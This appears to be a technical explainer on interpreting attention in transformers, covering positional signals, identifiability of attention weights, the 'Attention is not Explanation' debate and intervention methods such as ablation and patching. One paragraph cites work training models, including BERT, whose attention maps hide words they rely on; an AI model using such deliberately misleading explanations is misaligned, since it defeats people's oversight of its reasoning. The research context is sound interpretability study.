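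With RoPE or ALiBi, attention scores can still vary with distance when a prompt repeats one token. Fu and colleagues gave several language models a repeated word, such as "the the the", to separate the effect of position from that of content. Llama 2, which uses RoPE, and Bloom, which uses ALiBi, lost their attention sinks, and their attention became nearly uniform, decaying gradually with distance. GPT-2 kept its sink on the first token.

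The difference comes from where the position signal enters the model. RoPE and ALiBi change only the attention weights. If the input repeats one word, all the values are identical, and their average is the same under any weights, so the first token never gets a distinctive key. GPT-2 adds position vectors to the residual stream, so its token representations differ even in repeated text, and the circuit that builds its sink can work from the position signal alone.

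GPT-OSS uses RoPE, but it also kept its sink. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the extra learned score in its softmax, which takes a share of the attention that the model then discards. This extra score can reveal position. If it equals the score of every real token, the real tokens at position i hold i/(i + 1) of the weight. The head then outputs half of the common value at position 1 and 99 percent of it at position 100, so the next layer no longer receives identical vectors. The discarded share, 1/(i + 1), carries almost the same information as the 1/i in Kazemnejad and colleagues' construction.

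### How local averages show distance

Many recent language models alternate global attention layers, which can attend to the whole context, with local layers, which need less compute. A local layer may use a sliding window, which limits attention to the last w tokens. Some of these hybrid models, including the large open-weight model Kimi K3, use no positional encodings (NoPE) in their global layers. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) explains how the global heads can still distinguish near tokens from distant ones.

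Suppose a local head attends evenly over its window, and the projected values o are independent vectors with mean zero and length 1. The head's output at position i is

y(i) = [o(i) + o(i−1) + … + o(i−w+1)] / w

The output d steps earlier is an average of the same kind, and the two averages share w − d of their terms. Products of different values average out to zero, so the expected dot product of the two outputs is (w − d)/w². The squared length of each output is 1/w. Dividing the dot product by the product of the two lengths gives their cosine similarity:

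local similarity = [(w − d)/w²] / (1/w) = 1 − d/w

The similarity is zero once d reaches w, because the windows no longer overlap.

A global head that attends evenly instead averages all i + 1 tokens from position 0 to position i. The output d steps earlier averages i − d + 1 tokens, all of which the later output also includes. The dot product is therefore (i − d + 1) / [(i + 1)(i − d + 1)], or 1/(i + 1). The squared lengths are 1/(i + 1) and 1/(i − d + 1), so

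global similarity = √((i − d + 1)/(i + 1))

With a window of 128, two local outputs 10 steps apart have a similarity of 0.922. The similarity is 0.995 for two global outputs at the same lag when the later one is at position 1,000. The table compares other lags.

| Lag d | Local, w = 128 | Global, i = 1,000 | Global, i = 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.992 | 0.9995 | 0.9999 |
| 10 | 0.922 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
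| 100 | 0.219 | 0.949 | 0.994 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.895 | 0.987 |

Between lags 1 and 10, the local similarity falls by 0.070, while the global similarity at position 1,000 falls by only 0.0045. The local profile also stays the same at any text length, while the global one keeps flattening as the text grows, so local averaging gives later layers a stable measure of distance. This works because attention is spread across the window. If each token attended only to itself, neighbouring outputs would have no inputs in common.

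A global NoPE head can use this measure if its query and key matrices give similar vectors higher scores. Randomly initialized matrices do not do this on average. The theory therefore predicts that nearby vectors will be more similar from the start, but that the global scores will favour recent tokens only after training. Dawes and colleagues found both patterns in models with 120 million and 350 million parameters.

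Nearby words in real text are often related, which could produce the same pattern. When the measurements were repeated on random tokens to check this, nearby vectors were again more similar, though the global heads favored recent tokens less consistently.

Smaller windows also gave lower loss. When the local layers had no rotary encoding either, models with large windows failed to learn language properly. This fits the idea that the models need a clear signal of distance, but Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that changing the window doesn't isolate that signal's effect.

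Local layers can be recurrent instead of using softmax attention. If a recurrent layer multiplies its state by λ at each step, a similar calculation gives a similarity of about λ^d, which again depends on the lag d and not on the length of the text. The local layers in Kimi K3 are recurrent in this way, and Dawes and colleagues found the same pattern in small models with such layers.

Li and Cotterell (2026), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, give a more formal reason for combining global and local attention. They prove that in transformers with fixed numerical precision, global attention alone can recognise strings that begin with a given token but not strings that end with one, while the opposite holds for local attention alone. A model with both can recognise both kinds of string and more.

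One uniform head can provably recover every position, which lets a model find the last token, but only if its numbers are precise enough. With a fixed number of digits, 1/i eventually becomes indistinguishable from 1/(i + 1), and the model can no longer find the last token this way. In Li and Cotterell's experiments, sinusoidal and rotary encodings didn't make up for missing local attention, and the best local window was a single token. So local attention must do more than replace positional encodings.

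### Training, removing and shuffling

All the NoPE models discussed so far were trained without positional encodings. Researchers also remove the encodings from models trained with them, or shuffle the input and leave the model unchanged. These experiments can give very different results because they test different things.

| Comparison | What the model learned with | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Train without encodings | No encodings | Can training find another source of order? |
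| Remove encodings after training | Encodings | Does this model rely on them? |
| Shuffle the input | Either | Do the weights follow tokens or positions, and does order affect the output? |

The effect of removing RoPE from a trained head depends on what the head does. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of components and rotates each pair at its own speed. Urrutia and colleagues scored how symbolically and how positionally each pair behaved in several language models. Slowly rotating pairs were mostly symbolic, while faster ones were mostly positional. At the fastest speeds, some heads scored highly on both measures, which forces nearly uniform attention. A pair that hardly rotates already behaves almost as it would without RoPE, so a head that relies on slow pairs should lose little when RoPE is removed.

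Experiments on single heads fit this. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) reports the effect of removing the rotary phase, the part of the attention scores that comes from rotation, from one head at a time in three language models. In each model, the largest increase in loss on repeated sequences, which test induction, came from removing it from one of the two strongest previous-token heads. That removal raised the loss from 0.52 to 2.24 in Pythia-410m and from 0.30 to 0.91 in Llama-3-8B.

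*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) examines heads that attend to the options in multiple-choice questions. Removing RoPE from these heads, with their inputs held fixed, left the most-attended option unchanged in 94 to 100 percent of prompts. This suggests that where these heads attend depends mainly on content, though the result doesn't show whether the model's answers changed.

Holding the inputs fixed isolates the effect of RoPE's rotations in one head or layer. Removing the rotations from earlier layers too changes the vectors that enter the layer. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026), which studies attention in robot-control models, therefore tests these two cases separately. It first changes the rotations in one layer while keeping the same queries and keys, then removes RoPE from all the earlier layers and repeats the test.

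Later layers can also recover position information lost in earlier ones. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) switched off rotations in image models, which have no causal mask to supply position information instead. With every rotation off, a linear probe could no longer recover an image patch's row or column. With rotations off in only the first six of twelve layers, later layers restored 50 to 71 percent of the lost spatial structure. An experiment that removes early rotations and measures only the final layer can therefore understate their importance.

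A language model trained with rotary positional encodings (RoPE) can recover from their removal if it gets some further training. Gelberg and colleagues trained a RoPE model on 14 billion tokens, removed the encodings from every layer and trained it on another 2 billion. It ended with about the same perplexity as a model that kept RoPE for all 16 billion tokens, and lower perplexity than a model trained without positional encodings from the start.

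At twice the training length, the converted model retrieved the right one of several hidden items in 41.6 percent of trials, compared with 36.2 percent for the model trained without encodings and zero for the unmodified RoPE model. RoPE evidently helped the converted model learn something that remained useful after RoPE was removed. But the extra training changed the model's weights, so this result doesn't show that the original model could work without RoPE.

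Shuffling avoids this problem because it leaves the model unchanged, but it makes the input unusual. A language model's loss is higher on scrambled text partly because such text is harder to predict, so the increase is little evidence of how the model represents position. More controlled versions, such as the swap test of Urrutia and colleagues, compare quantities inside the model instead of loss. Mannes and colleagues shuffle the patches of an image while each position keeps its own rotation. Neighbouring patches then no longer look alike, so any remaining similarity between neighbouring vectors must come from position.

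In a NoPE model, shuffling the earlier tokens while keeping the last one in place also tests whether the causal mask has made the output depend on token order. This shuffle can't change the final output of a one-layer model, so any change in a deeper model must come through the mask. The attention maps may not show this effect. In the example with inputs of 3, 0 and 0, swapping the first two inputs changed the output from 1.83 to 0.83, while every attention row in both layers stayed exactly uniform.

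## Can different attention maps carry out the same computation?

Shuffling the inputs of that two-layer model changed its output without changing any attention row. Conversely, a head can have a very different attention row and still write exactly the same output. In the earlier example with four single-number values, this required a coincidence, but in a long context it doesn't.

### Changes that cancel out

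Suppose the weight on each position j changes by an amount c(j). The head's output stays the same if

c(1) v(1) + … + c(n) v(n) = 0

The new weights are valid if the changes sum to zero and no weight becomes negative.

Such changes exist only if the value vectors are linearly dependent, meaning that at least one of them is a linear combination of the others. Dependence isn't enough, because the changes in the weights must also sum to zero. For example, the values 1 and 2 are linearly dependent, but only weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give an average of 1.3.

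If four tokens have the values A = (0, 0), B = (2, 0), C = (0, 2) and D = (2, 2), then A + D = B + C. The head's output therefore stays the same when the weights on B and C each fall by some amount and the weights on A and D each rise by that amount, or the reverse.

| Row | A | B | C | D | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | (1, 1) |
| Only A and D | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | (1, 1) |
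| Only B and C | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | (1, 1) |
| Peaked on A | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | (0.04, 0.04) |
| Peaked on A, shifted | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | (0.04, 0.04) |

(Softmax can only approach the zeros in this table.) Half of the uniform row's weight can move without changing the output, but only 2 percent of the peaked row's weight can. Diffuse rows generally let more weight move this way because every position has some weight to lose. As much weight can move in a peaked row only if an average of the other values happens to match the value at its peak.

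Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. They prove that the weights are not identifiable once the sequence is long enough relative to the head's dimension. If a head attends to n tokens and each value vector has d components, changes to the n weights must satisfy d equations to preserve the output and one more to keep the weights summing to 1. This leaves at least n − d − 1 independent directions in which the weights can change. Softmax weights are always positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them positive and gives another valid attention map.

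The weights are therefore never identifiable if n exceeds d + 1. BERT's heads have 64 components, so an input of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 free directions. Under a causal mask, n is the number of tokens visible from a given row, so the theorem doesn't cover the first 65 rows of a 64-component head. In a head with 128 components, a row spanning 100,000 tokens has at least 99,871 free directions.

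Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of a row that has no effect on the output, and call what remains effective attention. The three rows in the table with output (1, 1) have the same effective attention, with weights of 0 for A, 1/6 each for B and C, and 1/3 for D. A's weight is 0 because its value is zero. The large peak on the separator token in BERT's middle layers also disappears in effective attention, which is consistent with the token's small weighted value norms. On Wikipedia text, effective and raw attention were identical up to 64 tokens and diverged as the input got longer.

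Effective attention weights can be negative and don't have to sum to 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant that keeps the weights a probability distribution. A more basic limit is that effective attention is always the same for attention rows with the same output, so it can't show which row the model produced.

The theorem also assumes that the weights can take any values, but a head has to compute them from a query and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that the size of the keys therefore matters too. With 64-component keys, a head can change its row of weights over the same tokens only by changing the 64 numbers in its query, so it can't produce most of the alternative rows.

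### "Attention is not Explanation"

A dispute about which alternative rows should count had started a few months before that theorem, over a different kind of network. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied bidirectional LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and produce a hidden state for each word. One attention layer averages the hidden states, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. The tasks were seven kinds of binary classification, such as judging film reviews and detecting diabetes in hospital discharge summaries, along with question answering and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

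Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should give different predictions. With an LSTM encoder, the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between attention weights and gradients was modest, ranging from 0.08 to 0.47 across the datasets. It rose to between 0.48 and 0.84 when they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately. They suspect the LSTM causes the mismatch because each of its hidden states can contain information from the whole text.

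To test the second expectation, they kept the hidden states fixed and shuffled the weights 100 times for each example. In many cases the prediction hardly changed, even when one word had held most of the weight. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical rows and about 0.69 for rows that put weight on entirely different positions. For many examples the search found weights close to this maximum. In one negative film review, the original row highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", and both gave a prediction of 0.01.

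The main exception was diabetes. When a summary did indicate diabetes, moving the attention changed the prediction, probably because a few words are decisive.

Some freedom to change the attention weights was inevitable in the binary tasks, because the final layer uses only one number from the average. A typical film review in the IMDb dataset has 179 tokens, so keeping that number and the sum of the weights fixed leaves 177 directions in which the weights can change without affecting the prediction. The experiments show how far the weights can move.

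The shuffling test is little use for studying diffuse attention, since shuffling a uniform row doesn't change it. The search also works on diffuse rows, and it shows that the final layer would often have given the same answer from a very different average of the same hidden states. But the search doesn't show that any trained model would produce that average.

### The reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) mainly objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them and chosen new weights separately for every example, even though training fits the attention layer and the rest of the network to each other. Jain and Wallace had already acknowledged that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce these alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be good without being the only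 one, and that the search for alternative weights needed a baseline for how much attention varies between ordinary training runs.

They proposed four tests for the binary tasks:

- Train the same network with its attention fixed to uniform, to see whether the task needs selective attention at all.
- Train the network from eight random starting points and compare the attention weights.
- Give the weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context, and see whether they help it.
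- Train a whole adversarial network to match the original's predictions while attending as differently as possible.

On two news datasets, uniform attention did almost as well as learned attention (F1 scores of 0.960 against 0.964, and 0.934 against 0.942). F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped these datasets because results from tasks that don't need attention can't settle the argument. The table gives F1 scores for the other four datasets, with the adversaries that they also used to guide the simpler network. SST consists of single sentences from film reviews, and the anaemia task is to tell chronic from acute cases.

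| Network and attention | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, uniform | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| LSTM, adversarial | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word network, uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word network, LSTM's learned weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word network, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

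Wiegreffe and Pinter emphasise that their adversaries are less extreme than the attention rows Jain and Wallace found separately for each example. But the IMDb adversary's attention had an average divergence of 0.615 from the original, not far below the maximum, and its accuracy didn't suffer. The result on SST was similar, with a divergence of 0.623. Such a large difference clearly reduced accuracy only on diabetes, where an adversary with a divergence of 0.409 still matched the original's score. So whole networks can predict equally well with very different attention, and the effect isn't limited to rows chosen for individual examples.

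The word-by-word network gives the best evidence for the other side. The LSTM's learned weights helped that network on every task, while the IMDb adversary's weights were worse than uniform ones, so learned attention does pick out informative words. Yet the adversarial LSTM still scored 0.905 with its own weights, presumably because its hidden states had carried information from the informative words to the positions it attended to. The test therefore shows that the original weights are a useful guide to the text, but not that the LSTM's prediction depended on them.

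The two sides ended up closer than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to a reader, from faithful ones, which match what the model computes. They accept that the adversaries are a problem for anyone who wants one faithful reading of an attention map.

The uniform baseline is the most useful of the four tests for interpreting a diffuse map. On the news datasets, a diffuse map would show little more than that the task didn't require sharper attention. On the diabetes dataset, selective attention raised F1 by about 7 points. But the uniform network is trained from scratch, so the comparison tests whether the task requires selective attention, not whether an existing network relies on it.

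*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) also objects that no model produces the weights Jain and Wallace found. But it extends their result by training models, including BERT, whose real attention weights are misleading because they are low on certain words the models still rely on. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022), however, reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter's training method failed to produce different attention in question answering and sentence-pair tasks. This may be because those outputs depend on more than one number, which leaves less freedom for attention to vary.

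### Brackets and uniform attention

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied transformers on a task with a well-understood solution. The models read sequences of nested brackets of several types and predict what may come next. After "[", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is "]", because "[" is the last bracket still open. The textbook method keeps a stack of open brackets, and earlier work had found heads that attend to the last open bracket. The attention map of such a head would seem to explain the model.

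Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer doesn't need this pattern. They assume that the first layer gives each bracket a vector that depends only on its type and depth. For the model to be correct at every length, the second layer must satisfy a "balance condition", under which a matched pair of brackets has no net effect on later predictions. The opening bracket's attention weight times its value vector must cancel the same product for the closing bracket. If the closing bracket's value vector is half as long and points the opposite way, that bracket needs twice the weight.

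The condition relates the weights to the values but allows many choices of both. Uniform attention satisfies it if the two values are exact opposites. If a prefix contains "[" and a matched pair of round brackets, the pair then cancels, leaving only the start token and "[" in the sum. Layer normalization removes the effect of dividing by the sequence length, and the MLP can determine that "]" may come next. This works without positional encodings, given a causal mask and a start token. Without the start token, "(" and "( (" would produce the same averages. Wen and colleagues also trained models with attention fixed to uniform, which were more than 99 percent accurate.

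Here the attention map is completely flat, but the model still recovers exactly which brackets are open. Cancellation among the value vectors makes this possible.

Wen and colleagues used ordinary training, which didn't constrain attention, to teach models with two layers and one head to process brackets of two types, nested up to four deep. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97 percent accuracy, but most of their attention maps didn't look like a stack. To measure how much the maps varied, they trained each design from 40 random starting points and summed the squared differences between the second-layer maps on one sequence. The average was 2.20 with positional encoding and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random maps. When they fixed the first layer to supply only bracket type and depth, the average fell to 0.24. Much of the variation may come from differences in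 what the first layer passes on.

These models weren't all doing the same computation, either. They were much less accurate on sequences about 16 times as long as those in training, and models that violated the balance condition more tended to do worse. Penalizing models during training for changing their predictions when matched brackets were put in front of a sequence reduced the violations and improved accuracy. The models had scored similarly on familiar data, but a quantity that combines weights with values revealed differences between them.

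### Predicting a rule without causing it

An attention map may be a sign of a computation even if the computation doesn't need it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify sequences of round brackets as valid or invalid. A rule that checks only for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and a rule that checks for proper nesting always gave the same answer on the training data. They give different answers for ") (", which has equal numbers of each bracket but is wrongly nested. All the models were at least 99 percent accurate on familiar data. On 1,000 sequences where the rules give different answers, some models followed the counting rule, some came close to following the nesting rule, and others did something in between.

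The researchers then looked for heads whose attention tracks nesting. In "( ) ) (", the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones by the third position, which makes the sequence invalid. They call a head hierarchical if its attention from the end of the sequence separates positions with such violations from all other positions in at least 80 percent of the relevant sequences. They used only familiar data to identify these heads.

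Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with a hierarchical head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new sequences. Of all the models that mostly followed the rule, 68 percent had such a head. The 96 percent figure is less impressive for two-layer models, since hardly any of them learned to count. A stricter test measured how often a predictor ranked a nesting model above a non-nesting one, where guessing gives 0.5. On training settings (combinations of depth and weight decay) that weren't used to fit the predictor, it scored 0.73 using the presence of a hierarchical head and 0.54 using the settings themselves. It scored 0.75 using general attention statistics that don't refer to nesting, so the hierarchical pattern isn't the only useful information in the maps.

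To test whether the heads cause the behaviour, Li and colleagues made every attention row in the trained models uniform. This weakened the nesting rule in models whose hierarchical heads attended to violations in the new sequences, as we'd expect if the model uses those heads to find errors. It strengthened the rule in models with what the paper calls sign-matching heads, which attended to the other positions in these sequences. Those heads had been suppressing the rule they were correlated with. Making one head uniform at a time gave the same pattern, with smaller effects.

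This reversal appears only when the heads are sorted by their behaviour on the new sequences, where a quarter of the sign-matching heads identified on familiar data switch to favouring violations. When Li and colleagues sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar data, which the predictions used, flattening tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. The result shows that a pattern can predict a rule while working against it, but not that most of the successful predictions came about this way.

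Sign-matching heads could predict which rule a model learns without causing it to learn that rule. Training that leads a model to represent nesting depth could produce the correct rule and also give the heads something to track, whether or not the rule depends on them. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads may be side effects of learning the rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar sequences.

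In 79 language models that turn statements into questions, they found a plainer case of attention predicting behaviour without causing it. Attention to the main verb's auxiliary, such as "does", predicted whether a model would correctly move that auxiliary or just move the first one in the sentence. But disrupting the attention heads responsible changed the models' behaviour by less than one percentage point.

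Replacing all of a model's trained attention maps with uniform ones lowered accuracy on familiar bracket sequences by only 0.6 percent on average, so the two kinds of map were almost interchangeable on those inputs. They weren't interchangeable on the unfamiliar sequences. Whether two maps are interchangeable can therefore depend on the inputs used to compare them.

### One computation in several heads

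All of these comparisons are of individual maps, but a layer adds its heads' outputs together. Suppose two heads copy the same feature from three tokens. Head 1 has weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and head 2 has weights of 0, 0.5 and 0.5. If head 1 writes the feature with a scale of 1 and head 2 with a scale of −0.5, the sum is 0.5 times the first token's feature and nothing from the others. Together the heads retrieve the feature from a single token, although both maps look diffuse and head 2 doesn't attend to that token. The two heads that predicted the softer spring used the same subtraction.

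Attention superposition is the hypothesis that models widely divide one computation among several heads, while each head takes part in several computations. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes why this might be useful. The output of a head's OV circuit depends only on the token it copies from. If the same earlier token should lead to one prediction after "B" and another after "D", a single head that attends to it from both places would write the same output each time. A model with more such patterns than heads has to combine them somehow.

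He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, cite an earlier constructed case in which two heads carry out five computations. To look for this in real language models, they trained a replacement for each attention layer with thousands of very simple heads, only a few of which are active at each token. In Pythia-160M, a small language model with 12 heads per layer, each replacement had about 6,000. Around a quarter of the simple heads corresponded to computations spread over several original heads. One simple head predicts "you" when an earlier passage suggests it, and two original heads contribute almost equally to this prediction.

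To test the idea in *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues broke attention in an 18-layer model into 100,000 features, each of which could use any mixture of the layer's heads. When they limited every feature to one head, the model usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features were harder for people to interpret. A more flexible method should fit somewhat better in any case. They call the result a moderate update in favour of superposition and compare their report to a talk at a lab meeting. They also found signs that some computations are spread over several layers.

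Other evidence is more anecdotal. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) identifies a feature for questions that begin with "Which", and several heads in one layer compute it together. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes heads that look the same on average but attend differently on individual sequences. It calls superposition a somewhat speculative explanation.

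A computation may also look divided because the researcher has divided it wrongly. A reply to *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* argues that the model may be using an algorithm the analyst hasn't understood. The method of He and colleagues is open to this objection. It forces every simple head to write in a single direction, so a head that copies many kinds of information must appear as many separate units. They also count the failure to interpret more than 90 percent of GPT-2's heads as evidence for superposition, but a head can be hard to interpret for many reasons.

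There is thus reasonable evidence that heads share work, but less evidence that sharing hides the work from someone who reads one map at a time. Both heads that predict "you" are recognisable induction heads, so either map would give a reader the right idea.

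## Which interventions show that a model uses its attention pattern?

Two models can attend differently and predict equally well, so comparing their attention maps can't show whether either model depends on its own attention weights. To find out, researchers change something inside a trained model, or in the text it reads, and see what happens to its predictions. The result depends heavily on what they change and what they hold fixed.

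### Removing a head

Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero, and mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over many texts. The rest of the model runs as usual. Mean ablation is usually safer. If a head writes nearly the same vector every time, later layers will have adapted to that constant, so zeroing it can hurt the model's performance even though the head carries no information about the text.

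If removing a head makes the prediction worse, the model was using something in the head's output. But removing a head removes both its attention weights and its values, so it doesn't show whether the attention pattern mattered. The pattern doesn't predict the effect of removing the head either. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) examines a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Two heads in its first layer have equally concentrated attention, with normalised entropies of about 0.22. Removing one of them has about five times the effect of removing any other head in the model, while removing the other has almost no effect.

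Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, looked for heads that collect evidence spread over many tokens. They gave Pythia-410M, a language model with 384 heads, prompts containing 200 tokens, each either B or C. They measured how much the model's preference between two unrelated answer words changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. When all the Bs came first, zeroing a single head removed 91 percent of this change, and replacing that head's output with its average from the opposite kind of prompt reproduced 97 percent of it. The same interventions on random heads in the same layer removed 2 percent and reproduced 5 percent. When all the Cs came first, however, zeroing 12 heads removed only 66 percent.

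### Heads that compensate

Removing one head can also understate its importance. If two heads do the same job, removing either has little effect, while removing both can have a large one (Kadem and Zheng, 2026, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*).

Other heads may also change what they write. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one after another. As the heads were removed, backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress copying did so less, until almost no suppression remained.

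Removing a head can lower the score by less than the head contributed, which looks like repair, even when no other head takes over. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a copying head adds 4 to the score of the right answer and an opposing head always subtracts half of what the copying head adds, so together they contribute 2. Without the copying head, the opposing head has nothing to subtract, and the score falls by 2 instead of 4. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) finds this kind of coupling in a well-studied circuit that completes sentences with a person's name. All seven heads that fitted the paper's rule were already opposing other heads in this way in the intact model.

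One remedy is to freeze every other head's attention weights while making the change, as Kamath and colleagues did in their name-copying test. This prevents the change from altering how other heads weight the tokens, although the values they average can still change.

### Blocking an edge

Researchers block an edge, the link through which one position attends to another, by setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax. The values and the other scores stay the same, but the other weights grow because the weights must still sum to 1.

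This can give a surprising result. Take a head whose weights on four past tokens, latest first, are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and whose values are 10, 20, 30 and 40 (again invented numbers). Its output is 20, of which the latest token supplies 4. Subtracting that token's contribution would leave 16. Blocking the edge instead raises the other weights to 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17, and the output rises to 26.7. In general, if the blocked token has weight w and value v, and the head's output was o, then

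change in output = w (o − v) / (1 − w)

Blocking an attention edge has no effect if the token's value v equals the attention output o. If n tokens have equal weights, blocking one edge changes the output by (o − v)/(n − 1), so with 1,000 tokens it has almost no effect. Testing diffuse attention therefore requires blocking groups of edges together.

Blocking attention between two positions leaves indirect routes between them open. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes this problem in models that answer questions about images. Even if the answer position can't attend to the question in any layer, the tokens between them can, and the answer position can then attend to those tokens. The experiment therefore measures only what direct attention adds. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) likewise keeps all the keys and values computed before the block begins, so anything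 the model has already copied from the image remains available.

Good experiments also block edges that shouldn't matter. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) blocks attention from a cultural identity to an item associated with it, and compares this with blocking attention from an unrelated identity to the same item. It also repeats the test on random heads from the same layers. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocks ten kinds of edge, either in every layer or in groups of four consecutive layers.

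*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) blocks attention to whole regions of a prompt, such as the instructions or the worked examples. This complements attention entropy, which can't show which region the answer depends on.

### Replacing the weights

Researchers can test a head's attention pattern by keeping its values and replacing only its attention weights. The simplest replacement gives every visible token the same weight. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses 1/(i + 1) at position i, counting from zero. If the prediction stays the same, the differences between the learned weights didn't matter for that text.

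If equalising a head's attention weights changes the prediction, the model probably depended on the differences between those weights. The exception is an idle head, which puts most of its weight on a sink and adds little to the residual stream. Equal weights make it add more, much as heads did when Xiao and colleagues dropped the first tokens from the cache. It is safer to keep the sink's weight and equalise only the rest.

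A less drastic intervention replaces the head's attention row with its average over many other texts. This preserves any preference for particular lags or positions and removes only the dependence on the current text. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, trained a language model with 144 heads. Halfway through training, they fixed the attention weights of the 36 heads whose attention varied least between texts, while the values still depended on the text. At the end of training, perplexity was 0.77 percent higher than in an ordinary model.

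Most of the chosen heads had diffuse attention. Their normalised entropy averaged 0.84, against 0.68 for other heads in the same layers, and they put 19 percent of their weight on the latest 64 tokens, against 41 percent for the others. The selection rule partly explains this, because it squares the differences between weights, which are always tiny when the weights are. But after Li, Tai and colleagues controlled for entropy and layer, variation between texts still predicted how much fixing a head's weights immediately harmed performance, with a rank correlation of 0.54.

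The rise in perplexity also depended on whether the model had time to adapt. Fixing a quarter of the heads at the end of training raised perplexity by 8.2 percent. Fixing them halfway through training raised it by between 0.66 and 0.78 percent for all five kinds of fixed pattern tested, including a randomly generated one. The small increase therefore shows that a model can learn to do without text-dependent weights in these heads, but not that the original model did not use them.

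Testing heads one at a time underestimated the effect of fixing them together. Among the 36 least variable heads, a quarter of the total, fixing a single head raised perplexity by about 0.06 percent on average. Those increases would add up to about 2 percent, but fixing all 36 heads together raised perplexity by 5.1 percent before further training.

When Li, Tai and colleagues removed half of all the heads, perplexity rose by 3.0 percent. When they instead fixed the attention weights of the same heads, it rose by 2.5 percent. Averaging the current values evidently helped a little even when the weights no longer responded to the text.

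### Patching from another text

Patching copies an internal quantity from a run on one text into a run on another. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of patch for a single head. Replacing the query or the keys changes where the head attends. Because other heads share the same keys, the experiment recomputes only the patched head's scores when it replaces them. Replacing the values while keeping the original attention weights changes the information the head gathers, and replacing the output changes everything the head writes. The control for each patch uses a random set of the same number of heads.

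A pattern patch is informative only if the two attention rows differ. Swapping one nearly uniform row for another can't have much effect, whatever the head does. The positions in the two texts also have to correspond, because a row that puts its weight on a name at position 12 will put that weight on the wrong token in a text where the name is at position 15.

Patches can create combinations that never occurred in training, such as attention weights from one text with values from another. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many common methods push a model's internal vectors outside their natural distribution. A bad prediction may therefore result from the unfamiliar combination. A successful patch can also mislead. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites work in which a patch succeeded through a normally dormant pathway,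 though other researchers dispute how common this is.

### Changing the text

Shuffling the past tokens tests whether their order matters without changing the model. Li, Khargonekar and Shen compared Pythia-410M's outputs on prompts with the same numbers of Bs and Cs in different orders. Changing only the order changed the difference between the answer words' scores by 0.32 to 1.85, so the model was not simply counting letters. For comparison, increasing the number of Bs from 50 to 150 changed the difference by 0.24 when the Bs came first and by 3.18 when the order was random.

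Shuffling affects every head, so a test of one head has to measure that head's own weights and output. Urrutia and colleagues' swap test similarly measures a head's own scores.

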